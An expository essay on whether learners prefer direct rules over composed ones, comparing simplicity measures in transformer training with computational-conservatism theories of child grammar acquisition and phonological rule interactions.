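# Do learners prefer rules that need no composition? Simplicity biases in children and in networks trained by gradient descent

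## Composed rules, direct rules and three meanings of "simple"

A simplicity bias is a learner's tendency to learn the simplest rule that fits the data it has seen. Linguists use such biases to explain how children acquire a grammar from a limited sample of sentences, and machine-learning researchers use them to explain why neural networks often give correct answers on examples they were not trained on. In both fields "simple" has more than one meaning, and a rule that is simplest in one sense may not be simplest in another.

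The problem shows most clearly when one candidate rule goes straight from input to answer and another chains several rules together. Someone who knows that Ann is Bob's mother and that Mary is Ann's boss can work out that Bob's mother's boss is Mary, while someone else may have memorised that answer. Chaining takes more work per question than memorising, but less storage once there are many questions. The linguists Theresa Biberauer and Ian Roberts use the label "computational conservatism" for general strategies that keep a child's grammar economical. Anyone applying such a principle to networks has to specify what the learner is economising on.

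### Why data alone never fix a rule

Doubling fits the pairs 1→2, 2→4 and 3→6, but so does 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) for any number c, because the added term is zero at 1, 2 and 3. For the input 4, doubling gives 8 and the formula with c = 1 gives 14, and nothing in the three pairs favours 8. A fourth pair would not solve the problem because, as *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out, infinitely many functions fit any finite training set.

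The philosopher W. V. O. Quine posed the same puzzle for words, and *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) discusses it as a problem for children. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" near a rabbit. The word could mean rabbit, animal, white thing, this particular rabbit, or rabbit parts that are attached to each other. Children face such choices with every new noun and mostly choose well, so psychologists have proposed biases that would narrow the options. One is the assumption that a new word names a whole object rather than a part of one.

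An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one generalisation over others that fit the same data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, and Gordon and DesJardins later broadened his definition. Bias in this sense is not a flaw, since a learner without any could only repeat its data. Relatedly, "no free lunch" theorems show that, without strong assumptions, no single learning algorithm does well on every problem. How much this matters in practice is debatable. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit that structure.

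### Networks and how they learn

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, adds the results and applies a fixed curve or threshold to the sum. Training a network means changing its weights.

Training starts from an initialisation, usually a set of small random weights. At each step of gradient descent, a program measures the network's error on some training examples, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the error fastest. In symbols, w becomes w − η∇L(w), where w is the set of weights, L is the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to the weights, and η is the step size. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight stays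 large only if reducing the error keeps pushing it back up.

The transformer is the network design behind current large language models. It turns each word or symbol into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other positions into each position. Information travels through the stack once for each word the model produces, from the bottom layer to the top. This matters for chained rules because a result that appears in a late layer cannot return to an early one.

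A network's bias comes from its design, training procedure and data, according to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). Predicting the bias from these is hard even in small examples. In one from *Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits* (2022), two simple networks that differ in depth (the number of layers) learn to classify the same three points but generalise differently, for reasons that are far from obvious. Researchers therefore mostly identify a network's bias by experiment.

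### Ambiguous training sets

The usual experiment uses an ambiguous training set, which fits two or more generalisations that only held-out items can tell apart. Kim (2022), in *Compositional Linguistic Generalization in Artificial Neural Networks*, gives an example with an invented word. A learner has met a few sentences in which suspects and thieves kick people, and the sentence "The man kicked the crog". It must then interpret "The crog kicked the victim". If it combines the meanings of the words according to their positions, the crog did the kicking. If it has tied the whole earlier meaning to the word "crog", the new sentence means that the man kicked the crog. If it falls back on the most frequent kicker in its data, the suspect kicked the victim. All three policies fit every sentence the learner has met, so its answer to the new one reveals its bias. Kim credits the design, which linguists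 call "poverty of the stimulus", to work by Wilson in 2006.

Warstadt and colleagues used the design to measure whether networks prefer grammatical or surface cues. They took versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that first learns to fill in missing words in a large body of text, and trained them further to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". A network could reach perfect training accuracy by using either the verb form, a grammatical cue, or the order of "the" and "a", a surface cue. In the test sentences, the two cues implied opposite classes. The team scored each network from −1, for consistent use of the surface cue, to 1, for consistent use of the grammatical one, and repeated this over 20 pairings of a grammatical feature with a surface feature.

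Control experiments first tested whether the networks could detect grammatical features such as main verbs, because a network that cannot detect a feature has no preference to measure. Networks with little pretraining passed many of these controls but still followed the surface cue when both it and the grammatical feature were available. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words preferred the grammatical feature with any regularity. Learning to generalise by a grammatical feature therefore took far more data than learning to detect it.

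The design's weakness is that the test items can only separate the candidates that the experimenter thought of. Warstadt and colleagues addressed one alternative by building the test sentences from different templates, so that recognising a template would not help. Kim raises a deeper difficulty, which is that "the composed answer" depends on a theory of how composition works. The composed interpretation of "kicked the bucket" involves a bucket if the rule combines the ordinary meanings of the words, but it is that someone died if the grammar has a special clause for the phrase. The experimenter therefore has to write down the candidate rules before the test can distinguish them.

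A single training run can also be misleading. Kim trained each of several networks five times, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Accuracy was always high on new sentences of familiar kinds, but it varied widely on kinds of sentence withheld from training. It is therefore safer to describe a bias as a tendency across runs.

### One step or several

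A direct generalisation is a rule or stored table that goes from input to answer in one step. A composed generalisation feeds the output of one rule into another to reach the answer. If f maps a book to its author and g maps an author to a birth year, the composed route from a book x to the year is g(f(x)). The direct route maps the book to the year without first finding the author.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found signs of both composed and direct rules in the same language model, a version of Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters. They decoded the numbers in its middle layers into words. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared among the decoded words. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear, even when the model answered correctly. Failing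 to find an intermediate result is weaker evidence than finding one, because decoding can miss a result stored in an unexpected form, though a second decoding method gave similar findings. Accuracy was only weakly related to the kind of rule the model seemed to use (r² = 0.22), so a correct answer to a familiar question is little evidence of which kind produced it.

We can use a small invented world to ask precisely which kind of rule is simpler. It has 1,000 people and 20 relations, such as mother, boss and best friend, and each relation maps every person to exactly one person. This gives 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 one-step facts. A two-step question consists of a person and two relations in order, so there are 1,000 × 20 × 20 = 400,000 two-step questions.

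| | Table of answers | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Stored entries for two-step questions | 400,000 | 20,000 facts and one rule |
| Storage for those entries | about 4 million bits | about 200,000 bits |
| Look-ups per two-step question | 1 | 2 |
| Stored entries for three-step questions | 8 million | the same 20,000 facts |
| Look-ups per three-step question | 1 | 3 |

The storage figures follow from formulas in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025). Naming one of N people takes log₂N bits, here about 10. With R relations, a table of two-step answers takes N·R²·log₂N bits, and the one-step facts take N·R·log₂N. Composing the one-step facts therefore needs a twentieth of the storage but twice as many look-ups.

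### Description length

Description length is the number of symbols or bits needed to write down a rule system and the data given that system. By this measure, the composed rules in the table above are much simpler than the direct ones. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that outputs the data, is an idealized version of this measure. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a learner chooses the hypothesis with the shortest total description.

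A rule's description length depends on the language used to describe it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows any assignment of lengths ℓ(f) to rules f as long as the sum of 2^(−ℓ(f)) over all rules is at most 1. This condition limits how many rules can have short descriptions, since at most 2^k can have a length of k bits or less, but it doesn't determine which rules those are.

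The figure of 20,000 facts for the invented world assumes a language in which a rule can consult the same list twice. A transformer cannot easily do that in one pass, because by the time it has found Bob's mother, it is already past the layers that hold the first list. The fact about her boss has to be stored again in later layers. Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers on questions of this type and compared how much they learned with how many weights they had. The results fitted two copies of each fact better than one copy or a full table. This support is moderate, because the comparison assumes a capacity of about 2 bits per weight and the team measured only about 1.6 on one-step questions. With two copies, composition needs 40,000 entries, so its advantage over the table falls from 20-fold to 10-fold, and it would have no advantage in a world with only two relations.

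Which hypothesis gives the shortest description also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes learning as a trade-off between the length of a hypothesis and the length of the data when described using that hypothesis. Suppose a learner sees only 5,000 two-step questions, drawn at random, and no one-step facts. A list of the answers has 5,000 entries, which is shorter than a composed account that must state the nearly 8,000 different facts those questions depend on. The two are equally long at roughly 16,000 questions, or 4% of the total, if the learner can reuse each fact and the rule itself is short. If the training data also includes the one-step facts, the composed account only has to add the rule, so it becomes the shorter of the two after very few questions.

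So the shortest description can be a direct rule. Yang and colleagues give an example from models that write out their working on nested problems. If the value of an inner problem stays visible in the text and happens to equal the final answer throughout training, copying that value is a shorter rule than doing the calculation. Copying fails once the two values differ.

### Derivation length

Derivation length is the number of rule applications needed to produce one answer, regardless of storage. By this measure the table is simpler at every size, because it needs one look-up whether questions have two steps or ten, while composition needs one more for each additional step.

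The extra step makes a task harder for a transformer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) explains that answering a two-step question without writing out the intermediate step takes two look-ups, in order, within one pass through the layers. This is difficult even when the text contains the facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50% on two-step questions about birth years stated in the text, where guessing would give 33%.

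### Reachability

Reachability is how easily a learning procedure arrives at a rule from its starting point. Unlike the two lengths, it depends on the procedure, the initialisation and the training set as well as on the rule.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap between what a transformer can represent and what it can learn. PARITY, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of ones, is short to state. A transformer can represent it, but training fails to find suitable weights. Changing any single symbol flips the answer, and functions that are sensitive on every input occupy so small a part of the space of possible weights that a random initialisation almost surely misses them. For long enough inputs, the proof also covers a function that just reports the first symbol.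 Few rules, if any, have a shorter description or a shorter derivation. MAJORITY, which asks whether ones outnumber zeros, depends on the entire string, yet transformers learned it reliably in the experiments. The theorem concerns random weights, and the claim that training stays within the same limits rests on experiments in which the bias persisted after training.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks that each draw a picture, such as a skull or a butterfly. People had already bred well-organised networks for these pictures by selecting images over many generations. Networks trained by gradient descent could match the pictures closely, but their internals were usually tangled, and reusable parts emerged only at certain depths and with certain wiring. The results show that gradient descent can fail to find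 a composed solution that exists, but not how often this happens elsewhere, because the evidence covers only small image-drawing networks and another model judged which weights counted as compositional.

### What a preference for simplicity predicts

In the world of 1,000 people, "learners prefer the simpler rule" gives no prediction until we specify a measure of simplicity. Composition is simpler by description length once the data are plentiful, the table is simpler by derivation length, and the answer for reachability depends on the training run. Even a specified measure may not be computable. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) requires a useful measure on networks to apply across tasks, be computable for large trained models and be optimisable in training, but finds these requirements still hard to meet together.

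Held-out questions can show which rule a network has learned. Suppose the training data omit "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" but include other two-step questions that start from Bob's mother and others that end with Ann's boss. A network that composes the two steps can answer the missing question, but one that relies on a table of answers can't, because the table has no entry for it. Now suppose that Bob's mother appears only as a one-step fact, never as the first step of a two-step question. A network that uses a single list of facts for both steps still succeeds, but one with a separate copy for each step fails, because training never put that fact into its first copy. Johnston and colleagues ran such tests on transformers trained with 17 relations. As expected of networks with two copies, the transformers succeeded when only the question had been omitted and failed when one of its steps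 had appeared only as a one-step fact.

The same team also produced the opposite outcome. They cut the number of relations to four and kept ten two-step questions in training for each one-step question. Reducing the error on a two-step answer then lowered the total error 2.5 times as much as the same reduction on a one-step fact. Very small transformers memorised two-step answers, learned almost none of the one-step facts and failed on every kind of held-out question. By the team's formulas, composition would have needed about half as much storage as memorisation, even with each fact stored twice. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the networks had filled their capacity with memorised answers, so learning the facts that composition needs would first have made their performance worse. If so, gradient descent could not reach the shorter, composed solution, because it takes small steps that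 reduce the error.

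## Computational conservatism in theories of how children acquire grammar

Around 1980 the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed Principles and Parameters, a framework in which much of a child's grammar is innate. Linguists call the innate part Universal Grammar. In this framework, all children start with the same principles and parameters, which are open choices such as whether verbs come before or after their objects. The child only has to hear enough speech to settle each choice.

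Biberauer (2017), in *Factors 2 and 3*, discusses a problem that a rich innate grammar leaves unsolved. A child with an innate choice about verbs and objects still has to work out which of the sounds it hears are verbs and objects. Linguists who want to assume a smaller innate grammar need something else to guide the child, and economy is one candidate.

### Three factors

In 2005 Chomsky attributed a speaker's grammar to three factors: the innate endowment for language, the input, and principles that are not specific to language. These principles include ways of analysing data and principles of efficient computation.

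Biberauer and Roberts (2016), in *Emergent parameters and syntactic complexity*, treat computational conservatism as a general principle. They use the term only once and spell it out through two more specific principles, Feature Economy and Input Generalisation. In their theory, children have no innate parameters. A parameter emerges where Universal Grammar leaves a choice open and the child settles it by applying these principles to the input.

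The innate part that remains is small. In Biberauer's version, it consists mainly of a format for writing features down and two operations, Merge and Agree. Merge combines two elements into a larger one, and Agree matches the features of different elements.

### Feature Economy and Input Generalisation

A formal feature is a property of a word that grammatical rules use, as distinct from the word's sound or meaning. Every language can express negation, but a child needs a formal feature for it only if the grammar treats negation specially, as it does in Afrikaans. "Ons is nie laat nie" ("we are not late") has two negative words for a single negation. Knowing what "nie" means does not explain why it appears twice, so Biberauer proposes that the child postulates a formal feature for negation. Under this proposal, children also postulate formal features when a meaning regularly has no word to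 express it, as in languages that drop subjects, or when a change in word order regularly changes the meaning.

Feature Economy is the principle that learners postulate as few formal features as possible, and Input Generalisation is the principle that they make the greatest use of the features they have already postulated. Biberauer and Roberts call the combination "Maximise Minimal Means". Biberauer (2019), in *Children always go beyond the input*, describes the resulting learner as conservative about adding features and liberal about extending them.

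Standard English uses "was" and "were" for different persons and numbers, but some British dialects have generalised one form to every subject. Others use "was" in positive sentences and "weren't" in negative ones, as in "They was writing" and "He weren't doing much else". Biberauer suggests that this second group reused a feature for positive and negative polarity, which children may acquire early because English auxiliaries behave specially in questions. The dialects fit Input Generalisation, but adult usage cannot show that children reasoned as she proposes.

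Biberauer regards Maximise Minimal Means as a general bias of human thought and cites parallels outside grammar. For example, most characters in the world's writing systems have three strokes or fewer, and people tend to analyse a sentence only superficially until they need more detail. These parallels make a general bias plausible, though economy could also have a separate cause in each domain.

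### The learning path for word order

Together, the two principles produce a sequence that Biberauer and Roberts abbreviate as NO > ALL > SOME. The child first assumes that no element has a given feature, then that every relevant element has it, and finally that only some do. Word order is one example.

The head of a phrase is the word that determines what kind of phrase it is, and the complement is the phrase that the head combines with. In "eat apples", the verb "eat" is the head and "apples" is its complement. In "pictures of Mary", the noun "pictures" is the head and "of Mary" is its complement. English puts the head first in both cases. Following a proposal by the linguist Richard Kayne, Biberauer and Roberts treat head-first order as the default and attribute head-last order to a feature that moves the complement to the left of its head.

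Suppose a child is learning a language with English words but an unknown word order. The child's first grammar has no head-last feature, so every head comes first. This grammar has the fewest features possible and leaves none underused. If all the input resembles "eat apples" and "pictures of Mary", the child never needs to change it.

Suppose the child hears "apples eat". The default grammar cannot produce this order, so the child has to add the head-last feature. Input Generalisation then extends the feature to every head, including nouns, so the child expects "Mary-of pictures" without having heard any noun with a complement. In a rigidly head-last language such as Japanese or Malayalam, later input confirms the guess.

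If the child instead hears "pictures of Mary", the broad rule is wrong. The child has to restrict the head-last feature to verbs, which requires a second feature that separates verbs from nouns. Biberauer's examples of languages whose clauses and noun phrases differ in head order include Chinese, Thai and the West African language Gungbe. Where only certain objects, such as pronouns, come before the verb, the child has to add a further restriction.

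| Grammar | Input that leads to it | Features needed | Level n in the hierarchy | Probability 0.5ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head comes last | "eat apples", "pictures of Mary" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every head comes last | "apples eat" | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Only verbs come last | "apples eat", "pictures of Mary" | 2 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Verbs come last only with pronoun objects | "them eat", "eat apples", "pictures of Mary" | 3 | 4 | 0.0625 |

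The last two columns show the path as a parameter hierarchy, a series of yes-or-no questions about how widely a feature applies. Is it present? Is it on all heads? If not, is it on a natural class of heads, such as verbs, or on a narrower one? Linguists call the broad settings macroparameters, the narrower ones meso- and microparameters, and those for properties of individual words nanoparameters. Biberauer and Roberts adopt a formula from their 2014 work with Anders Holmberg and Michelle Sheehan in which yes and no are equally likely at each step, so a setting at level n has a probability of 0.5ⁿ.

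The second row of the table describes an ambiguous training set. "Apples eat" fits both "every head comes last" and "only verbs come last". The held-out items, noun phrases with complements, distinguish the two rules. Input Generalisation predicts that the child will choose the broader rule.

This prediction is difficult to test on children's speech because children may settle basic word order before they can talk. Phrases tend to run from strong to weak stress in languages with object–verb order, and from weak to strong in languages with verb–object order. Biberauer (2018), in *Less IS More*, cites experiments in which newborns distinguished languages with these different rhythms, such as English and Japanese. If infants also use rhythm to work out their language's word order, they may complete the first steps of the path before they combine any words.

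The two principles also do not specify how much contrary evidence makes a child give up a broad rule. Under Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle, which Biberauer compares with her own model, a rule that could apply to N words remains productive as long as no more than N/ln N of them are exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. A child who knows 20 relevant words can tolerate about 7 exceptions, or 35%, while one who knows 1,000 can tolerate 145, or 14.5%. A small vocabulary therefore makes it easier to adopt a general rule. The calculation requires a list of known words, so it cannot explain what infants learn from rhythm alone.

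### What the feature count measures

Feature Economy uses description length, with features as the symbols. Biberauer (2019), in *Some thoughts on the complexity of syntactic complexity*, explicitly connects this to Kolmogorov complexity and suggests that children should acquire properties with longer featural descriptions later. Input Generalisation also leads to short descriptions, since a rule for all heads needs no clause restricting it to verbs.

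The probabilities in the table also correspond to description lengths. A setting with probability 0.5ⁿ has a code length of n bits, because −log₂(0.5ⁿ) = n, so each additional question adds one bit. However, the formula assumes equal odds, and the ranking of word orders depends on Kayne's default. If head-last order were the default, a language like Japanese would need no order feature and English would need one.

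Biberauer doubts that counting features is adequate. She cites work by Maria Teresa Guasti, who found that children acquire properties involving both agreement and movement more robustly than properties involving agreement alone. Properties involving both have longer descriptions, so a plain feature count predicts the opposite.

Biberauer and Roberts themselves depart from simply counting features when they compare whole languages. They classify languages by whether person, tense, case and word order each play a "strong" role, affecting many parts of the grammar, or a "weak" one. Latin is strong in all four and English is weak in all four. They predict that the Latin type is the least complex, even though it allows more features, because its features come in linked groups, whereas a weak setting leaves many separate choices. This measure is closer to the number of independent decisions than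 to the number of features. The historical evidence for this measure is mixed. By their account, the Latin type lasted for about 4,000 years in the Indo-European languages, but most branches have since lost much of it.

They also treat a grammar with individually listed exceptions as no more complex than one without exceptions, and as simpler than one with a special featural rule. A full minimum description length calculation would count every item on the list, but their measure does not, so a child could in principle memorise hundreds of exceptions without making the grammar any more complex.

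### Shorter movements and more compact structures

Roberts had earlier proposed a different kind of economy, the Least Effort Strategy (1993), in which a child gives each sentence the structure with the shortest movement chains that the grammar and the rest of the input allow. A movement chain is the series of positions that a word or phrase occupies during a derivation, from where it starts to where it is pronounced.

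French and English verbs show how the strategy works. English puts the adverb before the verb, as in "John often kisses Mary", while French puts it after, as in "Jean embrasse souvent Marie". On the standard analysis, the French verb has moved leftwards past the adverb and the English verb has stayed in place. "Jean embrasse Marie" fits both analyses because it has no adverb to show whether the verb has moved. A child who follows the Least Effort Strategy assumes no movement until a sentence with an adverb, or some other evidence, requires it.

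Robin Clark and Roberts built a related preference into a computational model, also in 1993. The model scores a collection of candidate grammars on the sentences it receives. A grammar is penalised most heavily for failing to analyse a sentence, but the score also includes an "elegance" term that favours more compact sentence structures. Elegance therefore matters most when the candidates fit the input about equally well.

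Both proposals measure economy sentence by sentence. The Least Effort Strategy's measure is close to derivation length, but it also counts how far an element moves. Elegance measures the size of the finished structure, which usually grows with the number of steps needed to build it. Neither counts how much the child must store in the grammar as a whole, so either can conflict with Feature Economy when a grammar with fewer features requires more movement.

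### Does computational conservatism favour direct rules?

None of the works discussed in this section derives a preference for direct rules over composed ones from computational conservatism. Reading the term that way is an inference, and how sound it is depends on which kind of economy is meant.

The Least Effort Strategy supports the inference best. A learner who minimises the work needed for each sentence should avoid an extra rule application if a direct rule gives the same result. The support is still indirect, because the strategy compares movement chains within a sentence and has nothing to do with whether a learner stores an answer or computes it.

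Feature Economy gives no such support to the idea that learners prefer rules that need no composition. Merge is innate in this theory, so combining elements adds no features, and neither does using the result in another combination. Composition can even reduce the number of features if it lets the child reuse existing ones instead of adding a special rule. Biberauer's wider argument for Maximise Minimal Means also favours composition, since she links the bias to Wilhelm von Humboldt's remark that language makes infinite use of finite means.

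Feature Economy makes no clear prediction for the invented world of 1,000 people, because the table of answers and the one-step facts are both lists of individual items, which the feature count excludes. A choice between direct and composed rules also arises in phonology, where one sound rule can apply to the output of another.

### Economy and caution

The Subset Principle resembles computational conservatism but concerns caution in generalizing beyond the input. Under this principle, a child chooses the grammar that allows the smallest set of sentences compatible with the input. The rationale is that children get little reliable correction. Suppose a child learning English wrongly decides that subjects are optional. Every English sentence with a subject fits that grammar, so ordinary input will never contradict it. A child who starts from the narrower grammar, in which subjects are obligatory,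 avoids this error.

A cautious grammar can have a long description. The most cautious grammar allows only the sentences the child has already heard, so describing it requires a list that grows with every new sentence.

William Snyder argues that children are "grammatically conservative" in their spontaneous speech: they do not use a construction productively until they have worked out that the adult language allows it and what its grammatical basis is. They therefore tend to leave things out rather than produce constructions that adults would reject. Unlike Feature Economy, which concerns which rule a child adopts, Snyder's proposal concerns when the child commits to a rule.

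The learning path seems to violate both kinds of caution, because a child who extends a feature to all heads has gone beyond the evidence. Biberauer replies that the broad grammar comes from ignorance of the finer distinctions and that further input can always overturn it. The reply works for word order, because "every head comes last" and "only verbs come last" allow different noun phrases, so hearing "pictures of Mary" contradicts the broader rule. It works less well where the broader rule permits an additional option, as with optional subjects. Nothing the child hears is then ungrammatical under the broader rule, so the child would have to notice that sentences using that option never occur.

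### Objections to parameters and hierarchies

Boeckx (2010), in *What Principles & Parameters Got Wrong*, argues that linguists should abandon parameters. In Chomsky's original theory, a parameter was a choice inside an innate principle. More recent versions have replaced most of those principles with a few general operations, which leaves no place for such choices. Boeckx argues that if "parameter" now means only a point that Universal Grammar leaves open, it is just another word for a difference between languages. He reports that Holmberg and Roberts, who defend the term, conceded at a workshop in Barcelona that the term, defined this way, is almost empty.

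Frederick Newmeyer reached a similar conclusion from data on many languages. A parameter was supposed to explain why several properties occur together, so that a child who learned one could infer the rest. Many of these groups of properties have turned out not to occur together reliably. For instance, linguists once predicted that all languages that can drop subjects would also allow questions like "Who did you say that left?", which English speakers reject. Boeckx lists this among the failed predictions and quotes Newmeyer's verdict that "parameter" is just jargon for a rule of a particular language.

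Boeckx reports that Roberts finds both extremes unsatisfactory. A single head-order parameter for the whole language fails because too many languages mix the two orders. Separate settings for each category or word can describe every language but make no predictions across languages. A hierarchy with a bias towards broad settings allows mixed languages and predicts that learners need more evidence to acquire them. Biberauer adds that even Newmeyer accepts universal limits on his language-particular rules, such as the requirement that every phrase has a head. She argues that rules of this kind would come mainly from general learning biases applied to the input. A learner choosing between a broad rule and a narrow one needs a bias whether the options are called "rules" or "parameters".

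Boeckx's own proposal includes such a bias, which he calls a Superset Bias. A learner who has fixed one local rule makes the same choice in later cases unless there is too much evidence against it. This is close to Input Generalisation, but Boeckx's learner builds the grammar from the bottom up. It would first settle on "verbs come last" and then extend that choice to nouns, whereas Biberauer and Roberts's learner applies the choice to all heads at once. Boeckx objects to treating a top-down decision tree as the path a child actually follows. He expects broad and narrow options to be available in parallel, in a structure more like a subway map.

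Biberauer has since dropped the idea that children test features in a fixed innate order, and now describes the hierarchy as a linguist's summary of possible learning paths. This answers the objection to an innate hierarchy, but in her account children still start with broad rules and narrow them.

A computational objection applies more to the older theory. Leivada and Murphy (2022), in *A demonstration of the uncomputability of parametric models of language acquisition*, studied a network of about 60 parameters for noun phrases in 28 languages. In such a network, the setting of one parameter determines whether the child has to consider another, and several paths can lead to the same parameter. A child can check two paths in two orders and three paths in six, and the number of orders grows factorially with the number of paths. For some parameters, they estimated trillions of unsuccessful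 computations before a successful one.

The result relies on their assumption that the learner cannot store the outcome of an earlier check and reuse it. A learner with even modest memory would avoid much of the repetition. Biberauer and Roberts's learner also has no innate network to search, since it considers a feature only when the input requires it. The estimate therefore counts against models that combine a large innate network with a memoryless learner, but has little bearing on Feature Economy or Input Generalisation.

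### Do children start with broad rules or narrow ones?

Marit Westergaard (2017) challenges the learning path more directly, arguing that the rules of early child language are smaller and more specific than linguists have assumed. In her theory, children extract micro-cues, small pieces of syntactic structure, as they analyse the sentences they hear. Universal Grammar supplies the features and the ability to analyse sentences, but the micro-cues are specific to a particular language.

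Westergaard studies several kinds of word-order variation in *The acquisition of linguistic variation* and finds no evidence for parameters in children's speech. Children seem to notice fine distinctions early and to generalise only within the relevant class or subclass. *Microvariation in multilingual situations* (Westergaard, 2021) extends this account of learning in small steps to second and third languages. For the invented language above, this theory predicts that a child who has heard only "apples eat" has learned something about verbs and has no reason to expect "Mary-of pictures".

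Swiss German children provide evidence on the other side. In main clauses of Swiss German, the verb that carries tense comes second. For adults, most embedded clauses don't allow this order, and the exceptions depend partly on meaning and context. Children master the main-clause order by about age two. In a detailed 2001 study, Manuela Schönenberger found that until age five they also put the verb second in many embedded clauses where adults do not. One child said "Ich weiss wo häts ä Schär", word for word "I know where has-it a scissors".

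Biberauer interprets this as the ALL stage of the path. On Schönenberger's analysis, the child's version of a word like "dass" ("that") has fewer features than the adult's and leaves room for the verb to move in front of the rest of the clause. The child stops moving the verb there after learning the extra features. If that analysis is right, the children chose a grammar with fewer features even though their embedded clauses then needed an extra verb movement. The Least Effort Strategy would have favoured leaving the verb in place. The comparison is tentative because, on an alternative analysis of the adult grammar, "dass" itself moves, which would give adults an extra step too.

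These errors count against the view that children's word-order rules always stay within narrow classes. They are less damaging to the micro-cue model as a whole, which allows for errors and attributes most of them to economy. The children presumably heard embedded clauses with the verb at the end for years before they retreated from the errors. Biberauer suggests that they could not yet use this evidence because the conditions on the adult pattern are complex. But without an independent measure of what a child can take in, her explanation would fit an early retreat as well as a late one.

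In an experiment by Carla Hudson Kam and Elissa Newport (2005), adults and children learned an artificial language in which a form appeared inconsistently. Adults roughly reproduced the proportions they had heard, while children tended to make the language regular. Some children never used the form, others always used it, and a few used it only in a grammatically defined context, such as with verbs that take an object. Biberauer matches these outcomes to the NONE, ALL and SOME steps. The SOME outcome was rare, which fits her claim that this step is the most complex.

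The match is weaker support for the path than it looks. The three outcomes came from different children, so they do not show that any one child goes through the steps in order, and difficulty remembering an inconsistent pattern could also make children regularise. The experiment also does not settle the disagreement with Westergaard. Its learners received input in which a form varied, whereas her theory and Biberauer's differ most over a form that is consistent with verbs and that the child has never heard with nouns.

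## People learning rules that apply one after another

It is easier to test whether learners extend a rule to new cases with an invented language than with children's speech. Bosch and Vaux (2025), in *Is there scope for scope in morphophonological rule induction?*, taught English-speaking adults a plural ending, "-ok", that became "-wok" after certain consonants. One group heard "-wok" after all plosives (sounds like p and g), so "kap" became "kapwok" but "pen" became "penok". Another heard it only after voiced plosives (like g), and a third after a wider class that included fricatives (like f). Participants then chose plurals for new words, some ending in consonants they had not heard in training. When they departed from the training pattern, they used "-wok" too widely in 82% of cases.

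These errors are evidence against the view that learners are cautious and stay close to their data. They fit Input Generalisation, although Bosch and Vaux explain them with Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle. How broad the rule was in training made no detectable difference, but the sample was small because only 33 of the 76 recruits passed all the checks.

That language had one rule. In a language with two rules, learners may also have to work out whether one applies to the result of the other.

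### Four ways for two rules to interact

Phonologists, who study the sound patterns of languages, distinguish a word's underlying form, which speakers store in memory, from its surface form, which they pronounce. Sound rules turn the underlying form into the surface form. *Modeling the Acquisition of Phonological Interactions* (Prickett and Jarosz, 2021) uses two invented rules to illustrate how such rules can interact. Harmony makes the second vowel of a word match the first in height, so e becomes i after a syllable with i, and i becomes e after a syllable with e. Palatalisation turns s into "sh" before i.

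If harmony applies first to the underlying form "ise", it gives "isi". The s now stands before an i, so palatalisation gives "ishi". This is a feeding interaction, because harmony creates the conditions for palatalisation. In a counterfeeding interaction, palatalisation applies first and changes nothing, because the s is not yet before an i. Harmony then gives "isi", too late for palatalisation to apply.

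With "esi", harmony has the opposite effect. If harmony applies first, it gives "ese" and removes the i that palatalisation needs, which is called bleeding. If palatalisation applies first, it gives "eshi", which harmony then turns into "eshe". This is called counterbleeding, because harmony removes the i too late to prevent palatalisation.

| Interaction | Derivation | Rules that change the word | Does palatalisation depend on harmony's output? | Does the surface form show why s did or did not change? |
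|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | ise → isi → ishi | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Bleeding | esi → ese | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfeeding | ise → isi | 1 | No | No, s is unchanged before i |
| Counterbleeding | esi → eshi → eshe | 2 | No | No, "sh" appears without a following i |

Phonologists call feeding and bleeding transparent, and counterfeeding and counterbleeding opaque. In an opaque interaction, a listener who hears only the surface form would think palatalisation had failed to apply or had applied without cause.

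The fourth column shows which interactions need a composed generalisation. In the two transparent cases, palatalisation depends on the vowel that harmony produces. In the two opaque cases, a speaker could apply both rules to the underlying form at the same time and get the right form. In "esi", for example, palatalisation changes s because an i follows it underlyingly, and harmony changes i because an e precedes it. Prickett and Jarosz describe a theory by John McCarthy that handles opacity this way, using one-step constraints that refer to the underlying vowel as well as the surface form.

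Learners who avoid composition should find opaque interactions easier than transparent ones, while learners who prefer short derivations should find bleeding and counterfeeding easier, because only one rule changes the word in each.

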